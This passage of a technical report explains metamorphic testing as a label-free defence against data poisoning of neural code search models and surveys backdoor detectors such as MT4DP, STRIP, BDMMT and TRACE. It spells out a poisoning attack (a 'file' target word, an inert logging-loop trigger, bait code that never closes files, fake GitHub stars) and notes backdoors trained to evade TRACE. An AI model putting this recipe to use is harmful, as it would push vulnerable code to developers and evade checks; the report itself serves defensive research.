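# Metamorphic testing as a label-free defence against data poisoning in neural retrieval models

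## How learned code search works, how it is poisoned and why it is hard to test

Metamorphic testing is a way of checking a program when nobody knows what its correct output should be. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Software engineers have used it since the late 1990s on programs such as compilers and search engines. In 2025, a group of researchers applied it to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants crafted examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns.

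Neural retrieval models rank documents or pieces of code by their learned similarity to a user's query. An attacker who poisons such a model can push chosen results up its rankings. The 2025 work concerns code search, where a developer types a request in ordinary language and gets back functions that other people have written.

### From a query to a ranked list

Older code search matched words, which are a poor guide to what code does. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a function named `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream`. It may be exactly what someone searching for "read JSON data" wants, but the function's name and the query share only the word "JSON".

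A code search model is a neural network that ranks code snippets by their learned similarity to a query in ordinary language. It usually has two encoders. One turns the query into a vector q, a list of numbers; the other turns a snippet into a vector c of the same length (128 numbers in the baseline models that Husain and colleagues built). The usual score for the pair is their cosine similarity:

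cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The search engine computes this score for every snippet in the codebase, sorts the snippets by score and returns the top few. *Survey of Code Search Based on Deep Learning* (2023) describes this general framework. Because c does not depend on the query, the operator can compute all the code vectors in advance. The alternative, a cross-encoder, is a single network that takes the query and snippet together. It cannot process snippets before the query arrives, and *Revisiting Code Search in a Two-Stage Paradigm* (2022) gives this as the reason it is slower.

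This arithmetic does not check whether the code works. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tested 23 configurations of current embedding models (models that produce such vectors), nearly all of which scored by cosine similarity. Each of its 939 small Python tasks had one working function and up to four copies, each broken by a single edit. The best model, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, always had a working function in its top ten but ranked one first for only 33.1% of queries. For each of the four leading systems, at least 91.5% of the wrong snippets ranked first were broken copies of the right function. Because the benchmark deliberately includes these copies, 33.1% is not an estimate of everyday performance. Still, a faulty function at the top of a ranking is not by itself a sign that anyone has tampered with the model.

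### Where the training pairs come from

Nobody has millions of real queries matched to the right functions, so developers of these models use each function's comment in place of a query, a practice that *Code Search based on Context-aware Code Translation* (2022) describes as common. The widely used CodeSearchNet dataset holds about 2.3 million pairs of comments and functions. Husain and colleagues collected them from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, which they sorted by popularity, measured by stars (bookmarks) and forks (copies).

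Training takes a set of these pairs and, for each comment vector dᵢ and its own function's vector cᵢ, tries to make the following quantity small:

−log( exp(cᵢ · dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ · dᵢ) )

The sum runs over all the functions in the set. The fraction is close to 1, and the whole quantity close to 0, when the comment's vector has a much larger inner product with its own function's vector than with any other function's. So training pulls the vectors of a matching comment and function together and pushes the other functions' vectors away. Such models still learn by this method, called contrastive training. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists several recent examples, including Nomic Embed Code, a seven-billion-parameter model.

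The training objective is vulnerable to poisoning because it treats every comment and the function below it as a match, and anyone can publish code on GitHub.

### Target word, trigger and bait

In *You See What I Want You to See* (2022), Wan, Zhang and colleagues used this opening to plant a backdoor in code search models. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular pattern appears in the input.

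The target word is the query word that activates the backdoor, here "file", which developers type often. The trigger is a pattern in a code snippet that the poisoned model has learned to favour, so it ranks the snippet higher when the query contains the target word. In this example, the trigger is a few lines that import Python's logging library and open a loop to write a test message. The loop runs zero times, so the lines don't change what the function does. The bait is the vulnerable code that the attacker wants developers to find and use. Here it is a function that opens and reads a file but lacks the line `file_object.close()`. A program that uses this function leaks resources. If a program doesn't close a file after writing to it, some of the data may stay in a buffer and not reach the disk until the file closes.

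The attacker publishes functions whose comments contain "file" and whose bodies begin with the idle loop. Fake accounts can star and fork the repository, which makes it more likely that someone building a dataset will collect it. Training treats these pairs like any others and raises the similarity between comments that contain "file" and code that contains the loop. The attacker then only needs to put the same loop into a snippet that contains the bait. When a developer asks how to "build a file path" from some components and return the contents, the version without the closing line appears near the top of the results.

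The backdoor works only when the query contains the target word and the code contains the trigger loop. Wan and colleagues found that in one poisoned model, built on a recurrent neural network, snippets with the trigger rose from about the middle of the list to an average position in the top 4.43% when the query contained "file". For other queries the trigger lowered their ranking, to an average position 82.68% of the way down the list. The backdoor is hard to spot by inspecting only the code or only the query, because real repositories contain plenty of dead code and "file" is a common English word.

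### The oracle problem

A company may want to know whether its code search model ranks results correctly. In software testing, an oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of judging a program's output when the correct output is unknown. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the "ground truth" as an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

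Code search is far from trivial in this sense. For CodeSearchNet, volunteers with programming experience made 4,026 relevance judgements on results for 99 queries, drawn from a corpus of about six million functions. When two or more people judged the same query and result, Husain and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous queries. For instance, what counts as "a valid word" depends on what the developer is building.

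More judges would not settle whether a model has been poisoned, because a fair judge could mark flawed code as relevant. For example, a function that reads a file but never closes it still does roughly what the developer asked for.

### Checking one output against another

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs are related as they should be, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, explain it with the sine function. A program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), with the angle in radians. Few people could say whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 12, about −8.858, and compare the two answers. If the second is, say, −0.5291, at least one of them is wrong. The tester has found a fault without knowing the true value of either sine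 or which answer is wrong.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the idea in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) to get more use out of tests that a program had already passed. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest can take a lot of work. But if every link runs both ways, swapping the start and the destination should leave the length unchanged, which takes only one more run to check.

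*Metamorphic Testing*, a later review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), defines the terms. A metamorphic relation is a property that should hold between the outputs for two or more related inputs. In the strict definition, it must follow logically from the function that the program is meant to compute. The tester derives a follow-up input from a source input, and a pair of outputs that breaks the relation is a violation. A violation shows that the program is faulty, but a faulty program can still satisfy the relation. For example, a sine program that returns 0 for every angle always satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x).

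In code search the two inputs are queries with the same meaning. For example, the source query might ask for code to build a file path, and the follow-up query would replace "file" with "document". A developer who typed either would want much the same functions, so the two rankings should roughly agree. They may differ in a poisoned model, because the swap removes the target word from the query but leaves the trigger in the code. This breaks the match between them, and the attacker's snippet falls in the ranking. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a detector on this relation in *MT4DP*.

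The sine identity is a theorem, so a violation proves there is a fault. It is reasonable to expect "file" and "document" to produce the same ranking, but a clean model may rank results differently because the words differ slightly in meaning. Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, accept relations based on what users expect, so the method still applies, but a violation is then only evidence of a fault. The detector therefore has to tolerate some disagreement and react only when the difference passes a threshold. The value of the approach depends on how often clean models cross that threshold, which can only be determined by experiment. A poisoned model can also escape detection, for example if the replacement word activates the backdoor too.

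### What "label-free" allows

This report calls a test label-free if it needs neither relevance judgements nor examples marked as poisoned or clean. That excludes comparing rankings with expert annotations and training a classifier on snippets known to carry triggers. It also excludes using a clean copy of the model as a reference, since someone would first have to certify its training data. The tester may still use other information, such as the model's similarity scores, a log of past queries, word frequencies and a list of synonyms.

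"Label-free" here means that the test can be run without labels. Measuring how well it works still requires knowing which queries the attacker affected. Tuning is a grey area. MT4DP has a weight that balances changes in rank against changes in similarity score, and Chen and colleagues set it to 0.7 because that value did best on attacks they had planted themselves. A company can adopt this setting without labels of its own, although the value was chosen using labelled data.

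It also matters which of three questions the tester wants to answer: whether a particular query is affected, which word is the target, or whether the model is poisoned at all. The first requires a verdict on a single search, which a live search service would need in order to hold back a suspicious result. For the second, the tester can pool many queries that contain the same word and count violations, so a few wrong verdicts do less harm. The third matters most to a company deciding whether to release a model. Counting violations by word does not answer it, because some word will always have the most violations, even in a clean model. To tell whether that word's count is suspicious, the tester has to know what the counts look like when there is no attack.

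### Scoring a detector

The usual measures are all calculated from one table of counts. The figures below are for MT4DP on a poisoned version of CodeBERT, a pre-trained model of code, where the target word was "file" and the trigger was a renamed identifier. The counts follow from the scores Chen and colleagues reported for 1,000 queries, 100 for each of ten frequent words. The 100 queries for "file" were poisoned.

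| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned queries | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Clean queries | 167 | 733 | 900 |
| Total | 219 | 781 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged queries that are poisoned, here 52 of 219, or 23.7%. Recall is the share of poisoned queries that the detector flags, 52 of 100, or 52%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean queries that it flags, 167 of 900, or 18.6%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. Here it is 32.6%. For comparison, a detector that flagged every query would have a precision of 10%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 18.2%.

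Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is 78.5%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same queries.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of tested items that are poisoned, which is 10% in this experiment. If only 1% of 10,000 queries were poisoned, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the detector would catch 52 of the 100 poisoned queries and raise about 1,837 false alarms. Fewer than 3% of its warnings would be correct.

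## 1998 to 2020: testing search engines without known correct results

In the 1998 report that introduced metamorphic testing, Chen and colleagues built each new test from one that the program had already passed. They assumed that the program still had a fault, guessed what kind, and chose a second input that would expose it.

One of their examples is a small program that searches for a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the number, and repeating. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place. But programmers often make mistakes in the line that splits the list, so the tester then searches for the two neighbours, 18 and 40. The program reports that neither is in the list, because it skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. The search for 25 happened to land on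 the right entry despite this error.

Chen and colleagues also intended the method for programs already in use, which produce too much output for anyone to verify. They had no general procedure for finding good follow-up tests. Finding them required knowledge of the problem, and they expected each kind of program to need its own approach.

### Why search engines suited the method

Recall, a common measure of a search engine, is here the share of all relevant pages that the engine finds. To calculate it, a tester has to know how many relevant pages the engine missed. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Automated functional testing of online search services*, point out that nobody knows this for the web. One estimate put the web at more than 200 billion pages in 2005, and in 2006 Google had indexed 25 billion. Judging the order of the results is no easier, because assessors disagree about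 the relevance of web pages, as they do about code.

Comparing the results of two related queries is much easier, and people often type related queries. Zhou and colleagues examined a log of 39 million searches by about 630,000 AOL users. About 42% of the users had repeated a search with at least one word added. These users would have reason to complain if the two sets of results contradicted each other.

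### When one set of results should contain another

Suppose that every page that satisfies query X₂ also satisfies query X₁. Then the results for X₂ should be a subset of the results for X₁, and there should be no more of them:

if Pages(X₂) ⊆ Pages(X₁), then Count(X₂) ≤ Count(X₁)

Zhou and colleagues derived three relations from this rule. Requiring an extra word or excluding a word should not increase the number of results, and accepting an alternative word should not reduce it.

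For example, they searched Google for "leakless dearer", and Google reported about 59 pages. According to its help page, Google returned only pages that contained both words. Nobody could tell whether 59 was correct, but adding a third word to the search should not have increased the count. Google reported about 169 pages for "leakless dearer negative".

The anomaly had several possible explanations other than a fault in the search engine. The index might have changed between the two searches, but Zhou and colleagues repeated both immediately and saw the same anomaly. The counts might have been rough estimates, so the researchers checked the last page of each list, where the count is usually most accurate. The counts there were 58 and 165, and 119 of the 165 pages were missing from the shorter list. Google might also have counted only pages above some relevance score, and the third word might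 have raised more pages above it. In that case, adding a word should often increase the count, but in a larger experiment it almost never did.

That experiment consisted of 5,400 tests on Google, Yahoo! and Live Search, Microsoft's search engine at the time. Each test compared two searches, and there were 200 tests for every combination of engine, relation and type of query. To allow for rough estimates in the result counts, Zhou and colleagues recorded a violation only if the lowest count for the narrower query was above the highest count for the broader one. Adding a word broke the relation in at most 1.5% of tests. Excluding a word broke it more often. With dictionary words, this happened in 4.5% of tests on Google and Yahoo! and 37.5% on Live Search. Accepting an alternative word could also break the relation by a wide margin. Live Search found 11,783 pages for "GLIF" but none for the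 broader query "GLIF" OR "5Y4W".

The failure rates also depended on the search terms. Google's were highest for popular searches, where excluding a word broke the relation in 15.5% of tests. Live Search had lower failure rates for popular searches than for dictionary words.

Comparing result counts misses many faults. An engine could return ten irrelevant pages for the broad query and five different ones for the narrow query without breaking the relation. An engine that never returned any results would also satisfy it. A stricter test checks whether a particular page is still returned when the query becomes narrower.

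Zhou, Xiang and Chen extended the method in *Metamorphic Testing for Software Quality Assessment* (2016), a study of Google, Bing, Chinese Bing (Microsoft's site for China) and Baidu. They based their relations on what users expect, since users rarely have a full specification of how an engine works. Xiang's master's thesis, *On automatic testing of web search engines* (2015), gives detailed results for the same four engines from more than 50 million queries over nine months.

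One of Xiang's examples is the exact phrase "tempted peaceably", for which Google found eight pages. The first was on a .com site, so it should have stayed in the results when Xiang restricted the search to .com sites, but it disappeared. Xiang made the same check for each of the other pages, using that page's own domain. Only the first disappeared, so the violation rate was 12.5%.

This relation can reveal a faulty domain filter, but not a relevant page that the engine misses for both queries or an irrelevant page that it returns for both.

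Another relation adds a page's title to the query that found it, which should bring the page up again. Under a third, which also checks rank, a page that comes first among all results should also come first among results from its own domain. Xiang counted a violation only if the page fell out of the top 50. In one case, Bing's top result was the site of the restaurant chain Chili's, which dropped out of the top 50 when the search was limited to .com sites.

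The table gives the average violation rates that Xiang measured.

| Violation | Google | Bing | Chinese Bing | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page lost after restricting to its domain, English queries | 2.6% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 15.4% |
| The same, Chinese queries | 5.0% | 8.1% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Page lost after adding its title, English queries | 9.5% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| The same, Chinese queries | 14.2% | 10.5% | 18.4% | 2.3% |
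| Top result falls out of the top 50 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Any of the top five falls out of the top 50 | 6.5% | 18.6% | 15.3% | 9.8% |

No engine was the most consistent in every test. Baidu lost the most pages for English queries but had the lowest violation rate when Xiang added titles to Chinese queries. The title relation is also looser than the domain relation, because the engine writes the title shown in its results. A violation may mean that the engine retrieved pages badly or gave the page a poor title.

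### When the results should stay the same

Some changes to a query should make little or no difference to the results. Microsoft researchers told Zhou that the company tested its own search service by checking that queries such as "today's movies in Redmond" and "Redmond movies today" brought up largely the same pages.

Zhou and colleagues tested a stricter relation based on file types. They searched for a random dictionary word and listed the first 20 plain-text files in the results. Then they searched for the same word with the command "filetype:txt", which should have returned the same 20 files in the same order. On Google, the two lists for "tumefied" had only one file in common.

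They ran 120 tests for each engine and file type and measured the share of files that appeared in both lists. For plain text the average was 41% on Google, 53% on Live Search and 75% on Yahoo!. For pages ending in .html it was 78%, 87% and 99%.

These differences are faults only if the command does nothing except filter results. Search engines rank a document partly by the links that point to it. When a user asks only for PDF files, an engine might count only the links from other PDFs, which would change the order by design. Zhou and colleagues replied that plain-text files contain no links, so their ranking should not differ between the two searches. If links were the cause, text files should have been the most consistent type, but their results overlapped much less than those for .html pages. The argument is weaker for PDFs, whose overlap was 56% on Live Search and 74% on Yahoo!, close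 to that for plain text on both engines.

Two lists can also contain the same files in a different order, so Zhou and colleagues measured how many places each shared file had moved. By this measure Google did better on plain text, with an average of 0.32 places, than on .html pages, with 0.79. They couldn't explain the reversal. Part of it may be because Google's two lists shared only about eight text files on average, compared with about sixteen .html pages, and files in a shorter list have less room to move.

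Xiang tested the effect of word order by sending 680 pairs of words, such as a city and a topic, to each engine in both orders every hour for 548 hours. On 13 January 2014, Bing found 25 pages for "Seoul traffic" and none for "traffic Seoul". Six weeks later it found about three million pages for each order, and the two top-50 lists shared 36 pages.

The score for each pair was the Jaccard coefficient, the number of pages that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one:

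J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the later "Seoul traffic" searches, this is 36 / 64, or 0.56. Google averaged 0.91 over all the pairs, or about 48 shared pages out of 50. The other three engines averaged between 0.52 and 0.54, or about 34 to 35 shared pages.

The Jaccard coefficient ignores order within the lists. A page could fall from first place to fiftieth without changing the score, although few people would then see it. The score also depends on how many pages the engine has to choose from. When Xiang restricted the searches to one domain, all four engines were least consistent on .com and most consistent on .lc, the small domain of Saint Lucia. Xiang concluded that engines perform better on smaller domains. But Bing found only about 40 pages per query on .lc, so its top 50 often included every page it had found, and reordering them couldn't push any off the list.

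Swapping the words in a query can show that a search engine is too sensitive to word order, but it won't expose a page that ranks too high simply because the query contains "traffic", since both queries contain it.

It isn't always clear that two queries should have the same results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use* (2018), imagine a student who searches Google for American inventors in English and then in Chinese, expecting similar lists. When the researchers tried it, Thomas Edison came first on the Chinese list but wasn't among the first five on the English one. Google may have had a reason to give different answers to readers of different languages, but it is still useful for the student to learn that the list depends on the language of the query.

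### Violations without a known cause

In *On applying metamorphic testing*, Andrade, Santos and colleagues (2019) adapted these relations to four search engines for academic papers: ACM, IEEE, ScienceDirect and Springer. They tested each of four relations 990 times on each engine. Shuffling the search terms made little difference on Springer, where the average Jaccard coefficient was 0.97, but the average was between 0.30 and 0.42 on the other three.

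Andrade and colleagues repeated their tests after IEEE updated its search engine. In one pair of queries, the source query was a set of keywords and the follow-up query added the title of the first paper found. When they counted a violation if that paper was missing from the new results, the violation rate fell from 12.7% before the update to about 5% after it. When they counted a violation if the paper no longer came first, the rate rose from 15.6% to 82.4%.

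A tester using only the first score would have concluded that the update was an improvement. Neither score shows why the ranking changed. IEEE's programmers may have introduced a bug or deliberately given titles less weight, and Andrade and colleagues caution that a violation may come from an engine's design rather than a programming fault.

Zhou and colleagues examined whether timing could explain the web engines' inconsistencies. They ran the same 100 queries every hour for four weeks in June and July 2008, again comparing .html results with and without the file-type command. Live Search was most consistent during the day and less so around midnight, perhaps because it was synchronising stored copies of its data. Google's average overlap varied between 70% and 76% with no regular pattern, and Yahoo!'s stayed close to 100%, but only the companies could have confirmed the causes of these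 results.

Zhou and colleagues also investigated whether commercial interests affected Google's rankings. They ran 200 tests with commercial search terms, found no correlation between the number of sponsored links and the consistency of the results, and concluded that commercial interests had not affected ranking quality. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that commercial interests had not made the rankings less consistent. If Google had moved its advertisers up by the same amount in both searches in a test, the two lists would still have agreed.

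Xiang found correlations with advertising on Bing and Baidu, but some were positive and others negative. On Baidu, for example, in hours with more advertisements, top results dropped out less often but swapping the query words changed the results more. Xiang saw no clear evidence of manipulation in these correlations.

Zhou and colleagues accept that satisfying their relations is necessary for a good search engine but not sufficient, since an engine that makes the same mistake on both queries passes. Passing one relation is also weak evidence that an engine will pass another. Xiang compared the engines' hourly scores on different relations and found few correlations. In Chinese Bing, more pages disappeared after a domain restriction during the hours when swapping words changed the results least.

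### Choosing a relation for code search

Ding, Zhang and Jiang (2020) extended the method to code search in *Metamorphic Testing of Code Search Engines*. They tested whether the engines worked properly and did not test for interference by an attacker.

A poisoned code search model can satisfy a metamorphic relation even while its backdoor is active. Suppose the target word is "file". If the tester reorders the words or adds another one, both queries still contain "file", and the attacker's snippet can rank near the top both times. To expose the backdoor, the follow-up query has to change the target word, just as the searches for 18 and 40 in the 1998 example reached entries that the faulty line skipped. Chen and colleagues do this in MT4DP by replacing the target word with a synonym.

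## 2019 to 2025: finding backdoors in classifiers by altering the input

In 2019, security researchers began using a similar test, in which they altered a suspicious input in several ways and measured how much the model's output changed. Most of this work concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. A backdoor in a classifier usually has no target word. Its trigger is a pattern in the input itself, such as a sticker on a road sign, that makes the model choose the attacker's class whatever else the input contains.

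### STRIP: blending one image with another

A trigger that works on any image should keep working even when the rest of the image is badly damaged. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect triggers.

To create a backdoor, the researchers stamped a small square in the bottom-right corner of 600 of the 50,000 training images of handwritten digits and relabelled all 600 as 7. The resulting model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. To test whether the backdoor could be detected, they blended an image of an 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn. The model's answer changed from blend to blend when the 8 had no square, but was always 7 when it had one.

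In the full procedure, the defender blends the incoming image with N clean images chosen at random, usually 100, and runs every blend through the model. For each blend the model gives a probability yᵢ for every class i, from which the defender calculates the entropy in bits:

H = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

The entropy H is 0 when the model puts all the probability on one class, and it rises as the probability spreads more evenly across classes. The defender averages H over the N blends and flags the image if the average is at or below a threshold.

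Suppose the defender makes four blends from a clean 8, and the model splits its probability between two digits each time: 50–50, 60–40, 80–20 and 90–10. The entropies are 1.00, 0.97, 0.72 and 0.47 bits, an average of 0.79. If the 8 carries the trigger and the model assigns 99% to 7 and 1% to one other digit in all four blends, the average is 0.08. With a threshold of 0.2, the defender flags only the image with the trigger.

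This formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether its answers differ between blends. A model that confidently read the four blends as four different digits would therefore also score close to 0. In practice, clean digits can score only slightly above 0. They averaged 0.196 bits in one experiment, about the entropy of a 97–3 split.

To set STRIP's threshold, the defender fits a normal distribution to the entropies of clean images and chooses the value that only a small share of them, such as 1%, would fall below. This fixes the false-positive rate in advance without any poisoned examples. However, the defender needs images known to be free of triggers, so STRIP is not label-free.

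With the false-positive rate set at 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits with the square. It missed no images containing a trigger in four other tests, which used different ones on digits, small colour photographs and road signs. For the road signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary classification.

### When the backdoor needs more than one thing

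Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor that worked on only some classes. With the trigger added, the model labelled 98.2% of pictures from seven classes, including aeroplanes and cats, as horses, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. They concluded that STRIP cannot reliably detect this kind of backdoor unless the defender has poisoned examples to learn from. The backdoor needs both the trigger and a picture from the right class, and blending in another picture can disturb the class while leaving the trigger in place. A code search backdoor likewise needs both its target word and its trigger.

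For text, Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words, since the trigger would usually survive. *BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested a text version of STRIP on film reviews, with a false-positive rate of about 5%. It caught 87.3% of the poisoned reviews when the trigger was a few characters swapped for lookalikes. When the trigger was a natural sentence containing "movie", "dinner" and "computer", it caught 6.2%, barely above the false-positive rate, possibly because all three words had to be present and replacing any of them switched the backdoor off.

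### Altering the model and not the input

Wei and colleagues proposed altering the model instead of the input. They borrowed the idea from mutation testing, in which software engineers put small faults into a program to check whether their tests catch them. Mutation testing is easy to confuse with metamorphic testing, which changes the input and leaves the program alone.

The reasoning is that a backdoor depends on a few neurons, while an ordinary classification depends on many. Random damage to the model will usually miss the backdoor's neurons, so predictions should change for clean inputs but stay the same for poisoned ones.

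The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so they retrain three copies of the model and plant a different substitute trigger in each. One uses altered characters, one uses chosen words and one uses generated sentences. The defender then makes 100 mutants of each copy, for example by swapping neurons within a layer or reversing the sign of their output. For any input, the defender measures the change in predicted probability between each copy and its mutants, which gives a list of 100 numbers per copy. The defender trains a small neural network to distinguish lists from poisoned inputs from lists from clean inputs, and flags a new input if any of its three lists looks poisoned.

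On the reviews with the three-word trigger, this method caught 89.4% of poisoned inputs with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. It did less well on short news items with altered characters, where it caught every poisoned item but also flagged 17.7% of the clean ones. It also requires much more from the defender than STRIP does, because the defender must have the model's weights, retrain the model three times and label a set of poisoned and clean examples.

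### TRACE: moving the background and covering the trigger

By 2025, researchers had extended STRIP's approach to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture and give each box a class and a confidence score. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes predictions that stay abnormally stable when the input is altered this way as a signature of backdoors that work on any input.

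An attacker can make an object detector report an object that isn't there or miss one that is. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a method that alters the input differently for each case.

To find triggers that create false objects, TRACE faintly blends a range of backgrounds into the picture and calculates the variance of each object's confidence score. The detector's confidence in a real object depends on the object's surroundings. In one example, the detector recognised a banana largely by the green plants around it, and its confidence fell when a fire was blended in. A trigger that the detector had learned to see as a person kept almost the same score on every background. Scores for stop signs are also unusually stable, because the signs all look alike, so TRACE discards objects that closely resemble a reference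 picture of their class.

That test can't find a trigger that makes objects vanish, because the detector draws no box for them and so gives no score to measure. Zhang and colleagues therefore paste a stop sign at many positions in the picture and treat a large change in the detector's confidence as a warning. The detector recognises the sign almost anywhere in a clean picture, but in a poisoned one its confidence drops sharply when the sign comes near the trigger and recovers when the sign covers the trigger completely. Covering the trigger can also make a hidden object reappear.

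TRACE combines the two measurements into one score:

score = σ(variance as the sign moves) − σ(variance as the background changes)

The function σ maps each variance into the range from 0 to 1. A high score means the picture changed too much in the first test, too little in the second, or both.

Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on 42 models with backdoors, where it averaged an F1 of 0.880 and an AUROC of 0.897. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random poisoned input a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. STRIP averaged between 0.53 and 0.57 on the same tasks, depending on the model and dataset.

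Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoored models to evade TRACE. On one such model, built to make objects vanish, TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.576. The backdoor still worked 75% of the time, down from 89% with the weakest evasion training. Zhang and colleagues take this drop in the success rate as a sign that TRACE resists evasion, but an attacker might well accept it to get a backdoor that TRACE can barely detect.

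### Perturbation discrepancy: scoring the text alone

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, do not need to run the suspect model at all. They use an ordinary language model, such as GPT-2, to calculate the log probability of a text, which is higher for more predictable wording. A second model then blanks out 10% of the words, in runs of at most two, and fills the gaps with words that fit. The short runs make it likely that at least part of the trigger survives. After about 50 such alterations, they calculate the discrepancy:

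d = log p(original) − average log p(altered versions)

They also scale d by the spread of the altered versions' scores and flag the text if the result is at or below a threshold.

Suppose a clean review has a log probability of −100 and its altered versions average −112, a discrepancy of 12. A poisoned review rewritten as verse might start at −150 and fall only to −153, a discrepancy of 3, because its wording was already improbable and changing a few words makes less difference. Ignoring the scaling, flagging discrepancies below 8 would catch only the verse.

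Peng and colleagues tested seven kinds of trigger on three datasets of reviews, offensive posts and news about Covid-19. The AUROC was lowest, at 0.65, for rare words inserted in the offensive posts and highest, at 0.98, for altered sentence structure in the same posts. In the latter case, the log probability of the input gave an AUROC of 0.95 before the defence altered it, so most of the evidence came from the odd wording.

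Peng and colleagues set the threshold using 200 texts that they knew contained inserted trigger words, which weakens the claim that the method needs no extra data. They then applied that threshold to other kinds of trigger. The average result was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for ONION, an older detector that looks for words that don't fit their context.

The method would be little help with a query such as "build a file path", which is ordinary English. Its score doesn't involve the code search model, so it would be the same whether that model was clean or poisoned.

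### Why the warning sign reverses in code search

In STRIP, the alteration destroys most of the image's content but leaves the trigger intact. A clean prediction should therefore change while a poisoned one stays the same, so too much stability is suspicious. The synonym swap that Chen and colleagues use in MT4DP instead keeps the query's meaning and disables the backdoor, so too much change in the output is suspicious.

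The table gives invented similarity scores for four snippets, with ranks in brackets. The tester searches for code that builds a file path, then replaces "file" with "document".

| Snippet | Poisoned model, "file" | Poisoned model, "document" | Clean model, "file" | Clean model, "document" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 (2) | 0.70 (1) | 0.72 (1) | 0.68 (2) |
| B | 0.68 (3) | 0.67 (2) | 0.68 (2) | 0.69 (1) |
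| C | 0.65 (4) | 0.62 (3) | 0.65 (3) | 0.62 (3) |
| Attacker's snippet | 0.80 (1) | 0.55 (4) | 0.55 (4) | 0.54 (4) |

In the poisoned model, the attacker's snippet falls three places and the others rise by one each, an average movement of 1.5 places. In the clean model, A and B swap places, an average movement of 0.5. A test that flags average movement above one place would flag the poisoned model's query and pass the clean one's. Flagging the more stable result, as STRIP does, would misclassify both.

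The trigger's location alone doesn't determine which result suggests a backdoor. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues study models that answer questions about pictures. They replace every word of the question at random and leave the picture, which may contain a trigger, unchanged. In code search too, the tester changes the text and leaves the trigger unchanged. But the backdoors Rong and colleagues study work with any question, so the model still gives the attacker's answer after the words are replaced. They therefore treat it as suspicious when the model repeats its answer with steady confidence.

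So a tester could also look for stability in code search by keeping the word "file" and changing the rest of the query. For example, a request to build a file path might become a request to compress a file. A clean model should return different functions, while a poisoned one might keep the attacker's snippet near the top.

*Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues, 2019) also looked for changes in a model's output, using metamorphic testing to detect adversarial examples. These are images that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a normally trained model misread them. The model had been trained on transformed images, so a small rotation had little effect on how it read a clean image but more effect on how it read a manipulated one. When one manipulated image was rotated by half a degree,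 the model's confidence that it showed a submarine fell from about 73% to 13%, and its answer changed to an aircraft carrier. A detector that combined many small rotations correctly classified up to 96.85% of new images as clean or manipulated.

The reversal also changes which clean inputs cause false alarms. STRIP wrongly flags a clean image if the model's prediction stays confident after blending, whereas a code search test wrongly flags a clean query if the synonym changes what the developer is asking for.

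## 2022 to 2026: attacks on code search and detectors that examine the code

The first detectors researchers tried on poisoned code search models came from image classification. They look for odd examples in the training data, rather than altering the input as STRIP does. They found few of the poisoned functions, and a second attack soon made the triggers much harder to see.

### How far the first attack moved a snippet

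Wan and colleagues assumed that the attacker has no access to the training process. Such an attacker does best with a common target word, because many comments in the training data contain it. They counted the words in the Python part of CodeSearchNet and chose "file", which appears in about 6.2% of the comments, and "data", which appears in about 5.1%. Their triggers were inert code, either the fixed logging loop or a loop whose details varied from one function to the next.

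To measure the attack, they took a snippet from about the middle of the ranking for each query q, added the trigger to get a snippet c′, and recorded its new position. The average normalised rank (ANR) is the mean position as a percentage of the full list C:

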